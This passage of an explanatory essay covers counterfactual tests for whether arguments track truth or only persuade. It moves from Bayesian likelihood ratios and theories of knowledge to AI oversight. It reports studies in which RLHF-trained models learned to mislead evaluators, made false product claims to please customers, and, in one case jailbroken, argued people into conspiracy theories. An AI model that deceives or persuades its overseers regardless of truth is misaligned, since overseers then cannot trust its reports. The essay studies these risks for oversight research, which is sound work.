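# Counterfactual tests for telling truth-tracking arguments from persuasive ones

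## Why being convinced is weak evidence

Counterfactual tests of argument are procedures for finding out why an argument convinced someone. A person may accept a claim because it is true and the argument showed this, or because whoever made the argument was skilled at arguing, and the two can feel the same to her. The tests fall into two families. In the *both-sides test*, she asks whether the same method would also have convinced her of the false answer. In the *survival test*, she asks whether her judgment holds up after rebuttal, further information, reflection or a change of evaluator.

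The evaluator, or judge, is the person or model that must accept or reject the claim. The arguer is the person or model trying to persuade the evaluator. The method is the arguer's general way of producing and delivering a case, as opposed to the particular case that results. The tests are useful when the evaluator cannot check the claim and has only the arguments to rely on, like jurors, most patients, or a minister reading a briefing on reactor design.

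People who oversee capable AI systems are ordinarily in this position too. They hand over work that they lack the time or skill to do, and that they are usually badly placed to check, and the system returns an answer with reasons to believe it. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) frames as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Some work doesn't have this problem, since anyone can run a program against a set of tests. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contrasts such tasks with fuzzier ones like designing a scientific experiment, where developers still rely mostly on ratings from human experts or other models.

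### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a method convinces an evaluator of 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones, and she starts at even odds. Out of 200 claims, half of them true, she will be convinced of 80 true ones and 60 false ones. When she is convinced, she is therefore right 80 times in 140, so she should be only 57% sure. If the method instead convinced her of 8% of false claims, she would be convinced of 80 true claims and 8 false ones, and she should be 91% sure.

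When a claim is true, a reader can see the same argument and have the same feeling that it must be right, whether the argument tracks the truth or is merely persuasive. The two cases differ only in whether she would still have been convinced had the claim been false. This difference is related to the condition that philosophers call sensitivity.

The *likelihood ratio of being convinced* is the probability of being convinced if the claim is true, divided by the probability if it is false. Here it is 80/60, or about 1.33, for the weak method and 80/8, or 10, for the strong one. By Bayes' rule, the odds after hearing the argument equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio. An evaluator who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand should go up to 13% with the weak method and to 53% with the strong one.

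A ratio of 1.33 is still some evidence, and many weak arguments can add up to strong evidence if their successes are independent of each other, given the truth or falsity of the claim. Ten independent successes would multiply the odds by almost 18 and take an evaluator from 50% to about 95%. Ten arguments from one skilled arguer, who picked them because they work on this evaluator, provide much weaker evidence than that.

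### Two essays by Scott Alexander

An evaluator doesn't know whether her second figure is 60% or 8%. In his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes how he came across a rough way to estimate it. When he was young, he read pseudohistory, including Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which seemed so plainly correct that he could hardly bring himself to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and found them devastating. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he kept switching sides for several rounds.

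Alexander stopped trusting Velikovsky's arguments after reading other cranks. Several were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have proved their theories, but the theories excluded one another. Noah's Flood cannot be a folk memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a shift in the Earth's orbit. If five incompatible theories all convince a reader, at least four of them are false. Alexander concluded that his own conviction was worthless as evidence in ancient history, and that he should accept what professors of archaeology believe. If he met a new argument in the field, he would agree that it made complete sense and still not change his mind. He calls this habit *epistemic learned helplessness*, and defends it as the correct Bayesian response when false arguments sound as convincing as true ones.

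Alexander's experience shows that arguments for false claims often convince him, but it does not quite show that they do so as often as arguments for true ones. He had also been reading some of the best work in the genre. The gap matters little where he applies his policy of ignoring arguments, because a likelihood ratio of 1.33 barely raises the probability of a theory that starts at one in a thousand. The policy's drawback is that someone who ignores arguments must get his starting beliefs from trustworthy people and will never find out by argument that they are wrong. Alexander concedes this. He thinks people who never acquire the habit are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is mistaken. He reserves the policy for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

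His other essay, Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, responds to the journalist Tim Harford's suggestion of fighting misinformation with engaging stories and documentaries. Alexander objects that a health agency can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both sides have good film-makers, he expects the two films to be equally convincing whatever the facts are. He calls a method that serves either side equally a *symmetric* weapon, and he includes rhetoric and violence in this class. An *asymmetric* weapon is stronger in the hands of the side that is right. His example is logical debate between two people who both want to be there, respect each other and are not playing to an audience. He argues that people who rely on symmetric weapons can at best hope "to win by coincidence".

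Alexander writes about good guys and bad guys, but in terms of true and false claims, a symmetric method has a likelihood ratio of 1 and an asymmetric one has a ratio above 1. LessWrong's wiki entry *Asymmetric Weapons* records a warning from Davis Kingsley that some strategies favour the wrong side. These have a ratio below 1, so an evaluator convinced by one should become less confident in the claim than she was before.

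| Convinces when claim is true | Convinces when claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, from 50% | Belief after, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 10 | 91% | 53% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 43% | 8% |

The ratio depends on the evaluator and the range of claims as well as the method. Alexander claims the advantage for logic only under ideal conditions, which he says may never occur in real life. He admits that a paper linking every disease to some obscure metabolic pathway can sound very convincing to him even when it is badly wrong. A specialist reading the same paper might well catch the error.

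### Training on human approval

The usual way of training AI systems, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make them more skilled arguers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that in RLHF, human annotators rank a language model's outputs and developers combine their rankings. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the human judgments, and adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher.

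Where annotators cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, this procedure rewards whatever convinces them. If a model answers half its questions correctly, and annotators approve 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 70%. The model could raise that rate to 80% by getting every answer right, or by making its wrong answers as convincing as its right ones without becoming more accurate. Both earn the same reward, but the second lowers the likelihood ratio to 1.

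Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two-choice questions about long passages, and programming problems. For the questions, they trained a model against two reward models, one built from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages (the task-specific reward) and the other from chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, a stand-in for how their human evaluators checked code. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, allowing three minutes per question and ten per program.

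Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points on the questions and by 14.3 points on the programs. Correctness barely moved. The evaluators got worse at their job:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
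| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column is the probability of being convinced when the answer is wrong (measured on items that the model got wrong both before and after training). It sets an upper limit on the likelihood ratio. Even if the evaluators had accepted every right answer, the ratio in the first row would have been at most 2.4 before training and 1.5 after it. Starting from even odds, being convinced could then raise the probability that an answer is right to at most 71% before training and 61% after it. The limit fell because the trained model's wrong answers were harder to fault. The model invented more plausible evidence and stopped switching between answers halfway through, and its faulty programs were less readable but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. Laziness does not explain the drop, since the evaluators spent slightly longer on the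 trained model's programs.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question what these figures show in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that, in the question-answering settings, the code never showed the reward models the passage. It also cut the passage given to the model in training so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Roughly a third of the programming prompts were truncated too. They reran one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward, using the full passages, a newer model, and prompts that had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows much about how far standard training leads models to do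 so.

Wen's team replied, in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that people with a few minutes cannot check a long article either, so a reward model without the passage is a realistic stand-in. That seems fair as a description of the evaluator, but it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model in training, because a model that has not seen the evidence can improve little except its persuasiveness. The effect also looks fragile. When Chandna and colleagues restored the truncation but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The numbers in the table are best read as showing what training for approval can do when the truth is mostly inaccessible, and they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary training.

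*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift in a simulated shop, where an assistant helps a customer look for a product with a particular feature and the researchers control what the assistant knows about that feature. They compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. Before training, the assistant claimed the feature was there in 87.5% of the cases where it was and in 11.8% of those where it was not. After training, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%. The likelihood ratio for a "yes" therefore fell from 7.4 to 1.4, so a customer who starts at even odds and hears "yes" should be 59% sure the feature is there, down from 88%. These percentages are close to the invented 57% and 91% above. The ratio covers only what the assistant claims, not whether the customer believes it, and an automated judge classified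 the claims. The researchers also compared the claims with estimates of the model's internal probabilities, and concluded that training had not made the model much more confused about the facts, even though its claims now tracked them less closely.

### Debate and consultancy

Research on this problem often uses one of two setups. In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. The experimenter usually assigns the system the wrong answer half the time, to measure how often judges side with it when it is right and when it is wrong. In *debate*, two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge weaker than they are. Researchers hope that false answers will convince judges less often when an opponent has a strong incentive to expose bad arguments.

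In a consultancy, one system argues for an assigned answer and no opponent replies. In the earlier experiments that *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews, stronger consultants won more agreement from judges and made them less accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate and consultancy with human judges of claims about COVID-19. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. One objection to such comparisons is that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not have chosen weakens the baseline. Elasky and colleagues therefore let the arguing system choose its own answer and measured the effect of adding a critic. In three of their five pairings of models, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with a critic, and rejected right answers about as often as without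 one. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference to the judges' overall performance.

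## Sensitivity and safety as models for the test

Philosophers trying to explain what knowledge is also make the comparison behind the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) takes an example from Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which a lawyer uses sophistry to lead a jury to a belief that happens to be true. The jurors do not gain knowledge, which shows that knowledge requires more than true belief. Several modern philosophers have tried to identify this extra requirement by asking what a person would have believed if the facts had been different.

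### Nozick's tracking account

Robert Nozick made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In the abridged text, Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), he starts with a person who truly believes some claim p, and adds two conditions:

- *Sensitivity*: if p were not true, she would not believe p.
- *Adherence*: if p were true, she would believe p.

Nozick holds that knowledge is belief that "tracks the truth", meaning that it meets both conditions. He called sensitivity the variation condition, as Roush (2012) points out in *Sensitivity and Closure*, and used it to analyse evidence as well as knowledge.

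Nozick illustrates sensitivity with a case like those Edmund Gettier made famous. You have good evidence that a colleague in your office owns a Ford, so you believe that someone in the office owns one. The colleague doesn't, but a stranger in the office does. Your belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. If the stranger had not owned a Ford, you would still have believed that someone in the office did, because of your evidence about your colleague.

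Nozick means adherence to cover not only the actual situation, where p is true and the person believes it, but also slightly different situations in which p is still true. He illustrates this with a story from Gilbert Harman. Someone kills a dictator, and the newspapers report it in their first edition. Then all the country's media falsely deny it, and everyone who hears the denial either believes it or stops knowing what to believe. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Had he heard them, he would have given up his belief like everyone else, so Nozick concludes that he doesn't know the dictator was killed.

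Both conditions concern what would happen if p were false, or true in slightly different circumstances, not every situation someone can imagine. Your belief that you are reading a page is not insensitive just because you could be floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate your brain to make you think you are reading. If you were not reading, you would be cooking or asleep, not in a tank. Similarly, an argument does not lose its force because someone can imagine a deceiver brilliant enough to make the opposite case look just as good. The deceiver matters if he might well have been the person arguing.

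Some philosophers have tried to prove that the tank story is incoherent. Nozick replies that the psychologists could feed the same proof to the person in the tank, along with a feeling that it is cogent, and he asks how much anyone can then trust that feeling. An evaluator faces a milder version of this problem when a skilled arguer can choose what the evaluator reads and partly control how convincing it seems.

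### Why the method matters

A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was well, to spare her distress. She would have believed he was well either way, so her belief is not sensitive, yet she surely knows that he is well. Alspector-Kelly explains in *Epistemic Closure* that Nozick's solution was to hold fixed the method by which she formed the belief. She formed it by looking at him, and if he had been ill, looking at him would not have convinced her that he was well. Becker and Black, introducing a collection of essays on sensitivity, describe the basic idea as the capacity of a person's way of forming beliefs to distinguish situations in which p is true from those in which it is not.

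Without the method clause, an evaluator would have to reject a good argument whenever a bad one would have led to the same belief had that belief been false. For example, a patient reads a careful trial report and comes to believe that a drug works, but if the drug had been useless, a salesman would have convinced her that it worked. The salesman's persuasiveness gives her no reason to doubt the report.

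Zhao's *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives* compares two wordings of the method clause in the sensitivity condition. The strong version requires that if p were false *and the believer used method M*, she would not believe p. The weak version requires that if p were false, she would not believe p *by way of M*. Zhao argues that the strong version rules out knowledge that people have by induction, while the weak one fails to exclude some beliefs that are true by luck.

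The same arguer can pass the weak version of the test and fail the strong one. Suppose an honest and usually correct expert argues for 95% of the true claims he considers and 5% of the false ones. He is so eloquent that he convinces the evaluator 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. He therefore convinces her of 76% of the true claims he considers and 4% of the false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 19 on the weak version. On the strong version, he has to argue for the false claim too, and he convinces her 80% of the time either way, so the ratio is 1. All the evidence comes from his choice of what to argue for, and his arguments add nothing to it.

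People rely on this kind of evidence whenever they trust an honest expert, and they are often right to. But the evidence is only as good as the expert's honesty and competence, and an evaluator who could check those would have less need of the expert's arguments. The both-sides test therefore uses the strong version, which measures what happens when the arguer argues for the false answer. Elasky and colleagues let the arguing system choose its own answer, so they measured the choice and the arguments together.

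### Safety

Ernest Sosa proposed in 1999 that safety should replace sensitivity. Safety reverses the conditional, requiring that if someone were to believe p, p would not be false. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A", but Sosa holds that this fails for statements about what would have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of George, who believes that no demon is deceiving him about everything. If a demon were deceiving him, he would still believe that none was, so his belief is not sensitive. But if he lives in a world without demons and was never at risk of meeting one, his belief could not easily have been wrong, so it is safe.

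On the standard theories of such conditionals, the actual situation is always the closest one, so Sosa's conditional, taken literally, would count every true belief as safe. Sosa therefore means the stronger claim that p is true in all nearby situations in which the person believes p. Duncan Pritchard's version, as stated in *Safety, The Lottery Puzzle, and Misprinted Lottery Results* (2009), is that in most nearby worlds in which the person forms her belief in the same way as in the actual world, she believes p only if p is true.

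"Nearby" is vague, and a case from Juan Comesaña exploits this. The host of a Halloween party asks Judy to direct guests to the house. Her directions are accurate, but if she sees Michael, whom the host wants to avoid, the party will move elsewhere. Michael never turns up. One guest nearly came in a realistic Michael costume, and if he had, Judy's directions would have sent him to the wrong place. Comesaña thinks the guest knows where the party is even though his belief is unsafe. A defender of safety can reply that the costume situation is not near enough to count, but then has to explain what makes a situation near. Timothy Williamson accepts that we may have to decide whether someone has knowledge before we can decide whether his belief is safe.

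This makes safety hard to use as a definition of knowledge, but Judy's case is still useful for designing the test. She is accurate with everyone except Michael, so a tester who averaged over all the guests would rate her as nearly perfect, which would not help him. Arguers can also treat evaluators differently, so a tester has to specify which evaluator the result is for.

### From conditions to probabilities

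An evaluator needs degrees where the philosophers' conditions give a yes or a no, and she can get them by replacing nearby situations with probabilities. Let α be the chance that a method convinces her of a claim if it is true, and β the chance that it convinces her if it is false. Let π be the share of true claims among those that the arguer puts forward. By Bayes' rule, when the method has convinced her, the chance that she is right is

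πα / (πα + (1 − π)β).

| Condition | Question about a method of arguing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Would it have failed to convince her if the claim were false? | β is low |
| Adherence | Would it still have convinced her, in slightly different circumstances, if the claim were true? | α is high |
| Safety | When it convinces her, is the claim nearly always true? | πα / (πα + (1 − π)β) is high |

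The likelihood ratio is α/β, which combines adherence with sensitivity. Safety also depends on π, so a method can be close to sensitive and still leave her wrong most of the time. Suppose α is 80%, β is 8%, and only 5% of the claims put to her are true. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are true and the method convinces her of 40 of them. The other 950 are false and it convinces her of 76. Only 40 of the 116 claims she now believes are true, or about 34%. If half the claims put to her were true, that figure would be 91%. To be right nine times in ten when only 5% are true, she would need a method with the same α that convinced her of fewer than one in 200 false claims.

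She can also be safe with a useless method. If 99% of the claims are true, and the method convinces her of 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, then 99% of the claims she believes are true. This is the probabilistic counterpart of what Alspector-Kelly calls vacuous safety. If a claim is false only in very distant situations, any belief in it is safe, even one that comes from an astrologer.

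Low adherence is a different kind of failure. A judge who accepts almost nothing short of formal proof might have an α of 10% and a β of 0.5%. The ratio is then 20, so starting from even odds, she is right about 95% of the time when she is convinced. But she also fails to accept nine out of ten true claims, so her rejection of a claim is only weak evidence against it.

An experimenter who wants to know whether a way of arguing helps should therefore measure α and β and leave π to whoever uses the result. Laboratories usually make half of their claims true, but a journal editor or a fraud investigator may face a very different share and can put that share into the formula. The laboratory figure for being right, 91% in the example, would badly mislead an investigator who sees one true claim in twenty. Even α and β carry over only if the claims are of similar kinds. If arguers can choose which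 false claims to defend, they will choose the ones that are easiest to make convincing, and β will go up.

### Truths that could not have been false

Sensitivity does not work for mathematical truths. The number 223 is prime in every possible situation, so there is no useful answer to what someone would have believed if it were not prime, and β is undefined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* concludes that sensitivity applies only to contingent truths, those that could have been false. Safety is instead too easy to satisfy, because a belief in a necessary truth can never be false and so counts as safe however the person came to hold it.

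Suppose an arguer convinces the evaluator that 223 is prime by showing that 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 do not divide it. She should ask whether the same argument would have convinced her that some other number was prime when it was not. It would, because none of those numbers divides 221, which is 13 × 17. From 200 to 300 inclusive, there are 16 primes and 85 other whole numbers. The argument would convince her that all 16 primes are prime, but also four of the others (221, 247, 289 and 299). So α is 100% and β is a little under 5%. If she applies the method to every number in the range, she is right in 16 of the 20 cases where it convinces her. She gets these figures by varying the question, without having to imagine that arithmetic is different.

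Alternatively, she can *vary the answer*. The largest prime factor of 221 is 17, and it could not have been 13. She can still ask an arguer to make the best case for 13 and see whether it convinces her.

Philosophers have tried a similar repair. *Modal Security* (2020) notes that a belief can be unsafe in two ways. The claim could easily have been false while the believer went on believing it by the same method, or the method could easily have led her to a different belief that is false. Only the second can happen with a theorem, as when the divisibility argument leads to a false belief about 221. Pritchard's safety condition also depends on whether the basis of a belief could easily have led to a false one. *Pritchard’s Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that his condition still has a problem with necessary truths, and that adding an ability requirement does not help. We can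 count how often a given kind of argument misleads without resolving this dispute, which is about what knowledge is.

Varying the question or the answer is also useful outside mathematics. Nobody can rerun the past to see whether a historian's case for one cause of a war would have been as convincing if the war had had a different cause, but one can ask the historian to argue for a rival cause.

The choice of wrong answer therefore matters. Saul Kripke made a related point about a well-known example in which Henry drives through a county full of barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. His belief that it is a barn is insensitive if a façade would otherwise have stood there, because the façade would have fooled him, but sensitive if the spot was unsuitable for a façade. In a test of arguments, the experimenter chooses the wrong answer that replaces the correct one. Suppose an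 evaluator accepts correct answers 80% of the time, plausible near misses 50% of the time and absurd answers 2% of the time. For the same arguer and evaluator, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 with near misses and 40 with absurd answers. The evaluator needs the ratio for the wrong answers that people are likely to offer her.

### What counts as the same method

A report by an epidemiologist is an instance of several methods. It is that particular text, an argument from statistics, something this epidemiologist wrote, and the product of three weeks' work. How often "the same method" misleads depends on which description is used. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Nozick counted two instances as the same method if the accompanying experiences were the same. *Sensitivity, Safety, and Brains in Vats* (2023) defends this rule but acknowledges that recent theorists have widely rejected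 it. Alfano argues in *Sensitivity theory and the individuation of belief-formation methods* that the need to specify methods exposes a fatal defect in the sensitivity theory.

If the method is *this exact argument*, almost every argument that convinces the evaluator will fail the test, because she would read the same words and react the same way whether or not the claim was true. A valid proof from true premises is an exception, because no false claim has one. The evaluator has to ask instead what the arguer would have written if he had been defending something false, so the text must be allowed to change.

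Describing the method by its *style* is more informative. Suppose an arguer uses worked calculations half of the time and anecdotes the other half, for true and false claims alike. His calculations convince the evaluator of 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, while his anecdotes convince her of 80% and 75%. If she starts from even odds and ignores style, the combined rates are 80% and 40%, so she should be 67% sure a claim is true when he convinces her. If she considers style, she should be 94% sure after a convincing calculation and 52% sure after a convincing anecdote. But once he learns that she gives credit for calculations, he will put more effort into producing misleading ones, and the 5% will rise.

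An arguer has less control over his own ability and resources, so the *arguer* and his *budget* are better things to hold fixed. A larger budget can make his arguments much weaker evidence. Suppose his single drafts convince the evaluator of 80% of true claims and 8% of false ones, but he writes 20 drafts, works out which one will convince her, and shows her only that one. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one convinces her is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81%, for a false claim and almost 100% for a true one. The likelihood ratio drops from 10 to about 1.2, although no single draft is more misleading than before. In practice the drop would be smaller because the drafts would not be independent, since an evaluator who knows the subject will reject all of them for the same reason.

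The evaluator has to pick the description of the method that matches her situation, since none of this shows that one description is the correct one. A rate measured with a single draft is weak evidence about an arguer who had 20 drafts.

### Inductive arguments, lotteries and closure

Some good reasoning is not sensitive. You leave a glass of lemonade with ice in it on the patio for four hours in 95°F heat, and you conclude that the ice has melted. If the ice hadn't melted, it would be because someone had put the glass in the fridge without telling you, and you would still believe it had melted. Alspector-Kelly reports this example, from Jonathan Vogel, as one of many problems for sensitivity that the method clause does not solve.

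The problem looks smaller when the test covers a class of claims. Suppose people leave out 100 glasses on hot days and 100 on cold days, and the ice melts in 99 of the hot-day glasses and 5 of the cold-day ones. If the evaluator is convinced that the ice has melted whenever the day was hot, and only then, she is convinced of 99 of the 104 true claims and 1 of the 96 false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 91. The argument from the weather is excellent evidence overall, even though it would fail on the one glass in the fridge. A test over a class of claims lets inductive arguments pass, but it does not detect the occasional exception.

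Lotteries are a harder case. Suppose someone argues that your ticket will lose because there are ten million tickets and one winner. He is almost certainly right, but he could say the same to every ticket holder, including the winner. Among tickets in that lottery, his argument therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and your confidence comes entirely from the odds. Most philosophers agree that you don't know you will lose. Safety can explain this, because you would have won if the balls had been arranged slightly differently, so the situation in which you are wrong is improbable but very near. The formula above doesn't include nearness, so by that formula your belief is about as safe as a belief can be. That seems to be the right result for deciding whether to make plans that depend on winning.

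Sensitivity also conflicts with *closure*, the intuitive principle that if you know p, and you infer q because p implies it, then you know q. In Dretske's example, you see an animal at the zoo that looks like a zebra and conclude that it is one. If it were not a zebra, it would be a rhino or something else that looks different, so your belief is sensitive. Its being a zebra implies that it is not a mule disguised as a zebra, but your belief that it is not a disguised mule is not sensitive, because you would still hold it if the animal were one. So on Nozick's account you can know that it is a zebra without knowing that it is not a disguised mule. Keith DeRose calls statements like this "abominable conjunctions", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry they are the main reason why most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a condition on knowledge. Safety avoids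 the result in this case, but not in all cases. Zhao, in *Sensitivity, Safety, and Epistemic Closure*, argues that the two are on a par once both are relative to a method.

For evidence, though, the failure is not strange, because the same observation can be strong evidence for a claim and weak evidence against something the claim implies. Suppose that before looking, you think there is a 90% chance that an animal is a zebra, a 9.9% chance that it is some other ordinary animal and a 0.1% chance that it is a disguised mule. You then see that it looks exactly like a zebra. This rules out the other ordinary animals, so the probability that it is a zebra rises from 90% to about 99.89%. But the probability that it is *not* a disguised mule falls slightly, from 99.9% to about 99.89%, because a disguised mule would look the same.

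An argument can be good evidence for a claim but not for something that follows from it. An auditor's report may be good evidence that a company's accounts are in order. If they are, the company did not bribe the auditor to sign false ones. But a bribed auditor would have written a similar report, so the report cannot rule out a bribe. An evaluator should therefore test a method on the claim she intends to rely on, not on another claim that implies it.

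Alspector-Kelly, drawing on work by Roger White, describes an extreme case of this. Someone looks at an animal to find out whether it is a mule disguised as a zebra. If it looks like a zebra, he infers that it is a zebra and so not a disguised mule. If it doesn't look like a zebra, he infers that it is not a mule disguised as one. He can work out in advance that he will reach the same conclusion whatever he sees and whatever the animal is. Alspector-Kelly finds it very plausible that no such method can give anyone a reason to believe the conclusion.

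### The both-sides test, stated exactly

To run the test, an experimenter needs a set of questions, each with a correct answer and at least one wrong answer that someone might seriously defend.

The experimenter varies the answer that the arguer has to defend, assigning the correct answer in some trials and a wrong one in others. The arguer makes the best case he can each time, and may change his evidence, structure and style to suit the answer.

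*What stays fixed* is everything else that could affect the result:

- the arguer, including his skill and what he knows about the question
- his budget of time, drafts and length
- the rules, such as whether the evaluator can ask questions or an opponent can reply
- the evaluator, or the group from which the experimenter draws evaluators, with the same background knowledge and time to decide
- the kind and difficulty of the questions.

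Each evaluator sees the case for only one answer to a question, unless the rules being tested call for more. The experimenter records α, the rate at which evaluators accept the assigned answer when it is correct, and β, the rate at which they accept it when it is wrong. The method passes if β is below a limit chosen in advance and α is well above β. How low the limit should be depends on π, the share of claims that the evaluator expects to be true.

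The experimenter should also ask evaluators for their view before they hear any argument, because some of the gap between α and β may come from what they already know. Suppose they would accept 70% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones with no argument, and they accept 80% and 30% after hearing one. The arguments have raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers by ten points, so the truth advantage, meaning how much further a method moves evaluators when it argues for the true answer than for the false one, is zero. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 3.5 to about 2.7.

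An evaluator cannot measure α and β on a question whose answer nobody knows. She can use rates from similar questions with known answers, and she can also have the arguer defend both answers, each to a different evaluator. Suppose exactly one of two answers is correct, the evaluators judge independently, and α and β are 80% and 8% as before. If the case for one answer succeeds and the case for the other fails, the likelihood ratio for the successful answer is (0.80 × 0.92) / (0.08 × 0.20), or 46, compared with 10 from the successful case alone. If both cases succeed, the ratio is 1, so together they give her no evidence for either answer.

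## Experiments that argue both sides

Researchers have run versions of this test on people and on AI models. In the usual design, a random draw decides whether the arguer must defend the true answer or a false one. The participant rates how likely a claim is to be true, talks with the arguer in a chat window, and rates the claim again. The researchers then compare how far beliefs moved towards true answers with how far they moved towards false ones.

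Assigning sides at random prevents the arguer's own choice of side, which is itself evidence, from affecting the result. Both sides have the same time limit, maximum length and interface, but their arguments may differ. If there is more evidence for true answers, the arguments for them may contain more facts, and the experiment should detect that difference.

Well-informed participants can distort the comparison. Someone who gives the true answer a 90% chance can move only 10 points towards it but 90 points away, so a method could seem to favour falsehood because its audience knew a lot. Experimenters can reduce this problem by recruiting people who start near 50%, or by having the arguer always oppose the participant's first answer.

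*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes a general form of the comparison, the *agent score difference*, which is the reward an arguer earns by arguing for the true answer minus the reward it earns by arguing for the false one. The reward depends on the probability the judge gives to the arguer's answer after hearing the case. Suppose the judge gives the true answer 80% after hearing the case for it, and the false answer 30% after hearing the case for that answer. If the reward is the probability itself, the difference is 0.5. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability, the difference is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98, the logarithm of a ratio similar in form to the likelihood ratio.

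The agent score difference works for any arrangement of arguers and judges, including debate and consultancy. It also avoids a flaw in the more obvious measure, the judge's accuracy. Current language models mostly tell the truth, so a judge who believes whatever they say may be more accurate than one who weighs their arguments, even though she provides no oversight. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, the trusting judge is right 95% of the time. But she would believe its case for a false answer as readily as its case for a true one, so the agent score difference is zero.

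### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran the test with 2,724 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, often one about the assassination of John F. Kennedy or COVID-19. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory in a conversation of up to ten messages from the participant.

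They ran three experiments. One used a "jailbroken" version of the model with almost none of its safeguards, and another used the standard version. The last used the standard version with an added instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments. If we count rejecting the theory as the true answer, the average movements were:

| Version of GPT-4o | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Truth advantage |
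|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 12.1 points | 13.7 points | −1.6 |
| Standard | 12.9 points | 11.9 points | +1.0 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 11.2 points | 4.8 points | +6.4 |

The gaps in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. So by default the model moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from one, and OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference.

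Participants also could not have relied on how good the arguments seemed. They rated the jailbroken model's case for a theory slightly higher than its case against (4.1 vs. 3.8 out of 5), found it more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI increased more after hearing it. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so Costello and colleagues suggest that the model seemed friendlier when arguing for a theory because it was agreeing with them, whereas arguing against one meant challenging them.

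The average shifts were equal, but their spread differed. With the jailbroken model, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. Small shifts were more common among those who heard the case for it. A shift of 40 points or more is therefore some evidence that the model was arguing against the conspiracy, with a likelihood ratio of 2. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the data, so it needs to be confirmed in another experiment.

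After the conversations in favour of a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the jailbroken experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. This suggests that people can correct such beliefs easily, but participants heard the rebuttal together with the researchers' admission of deception. Participants whom the AI had argued out of a theory received no matching rebuttal, so the experiment can't show whether true beliefs withstand rebuttal better than false ones. It also didn't follow participants for weeks to see which changes lasted.

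### Refusals and paltering

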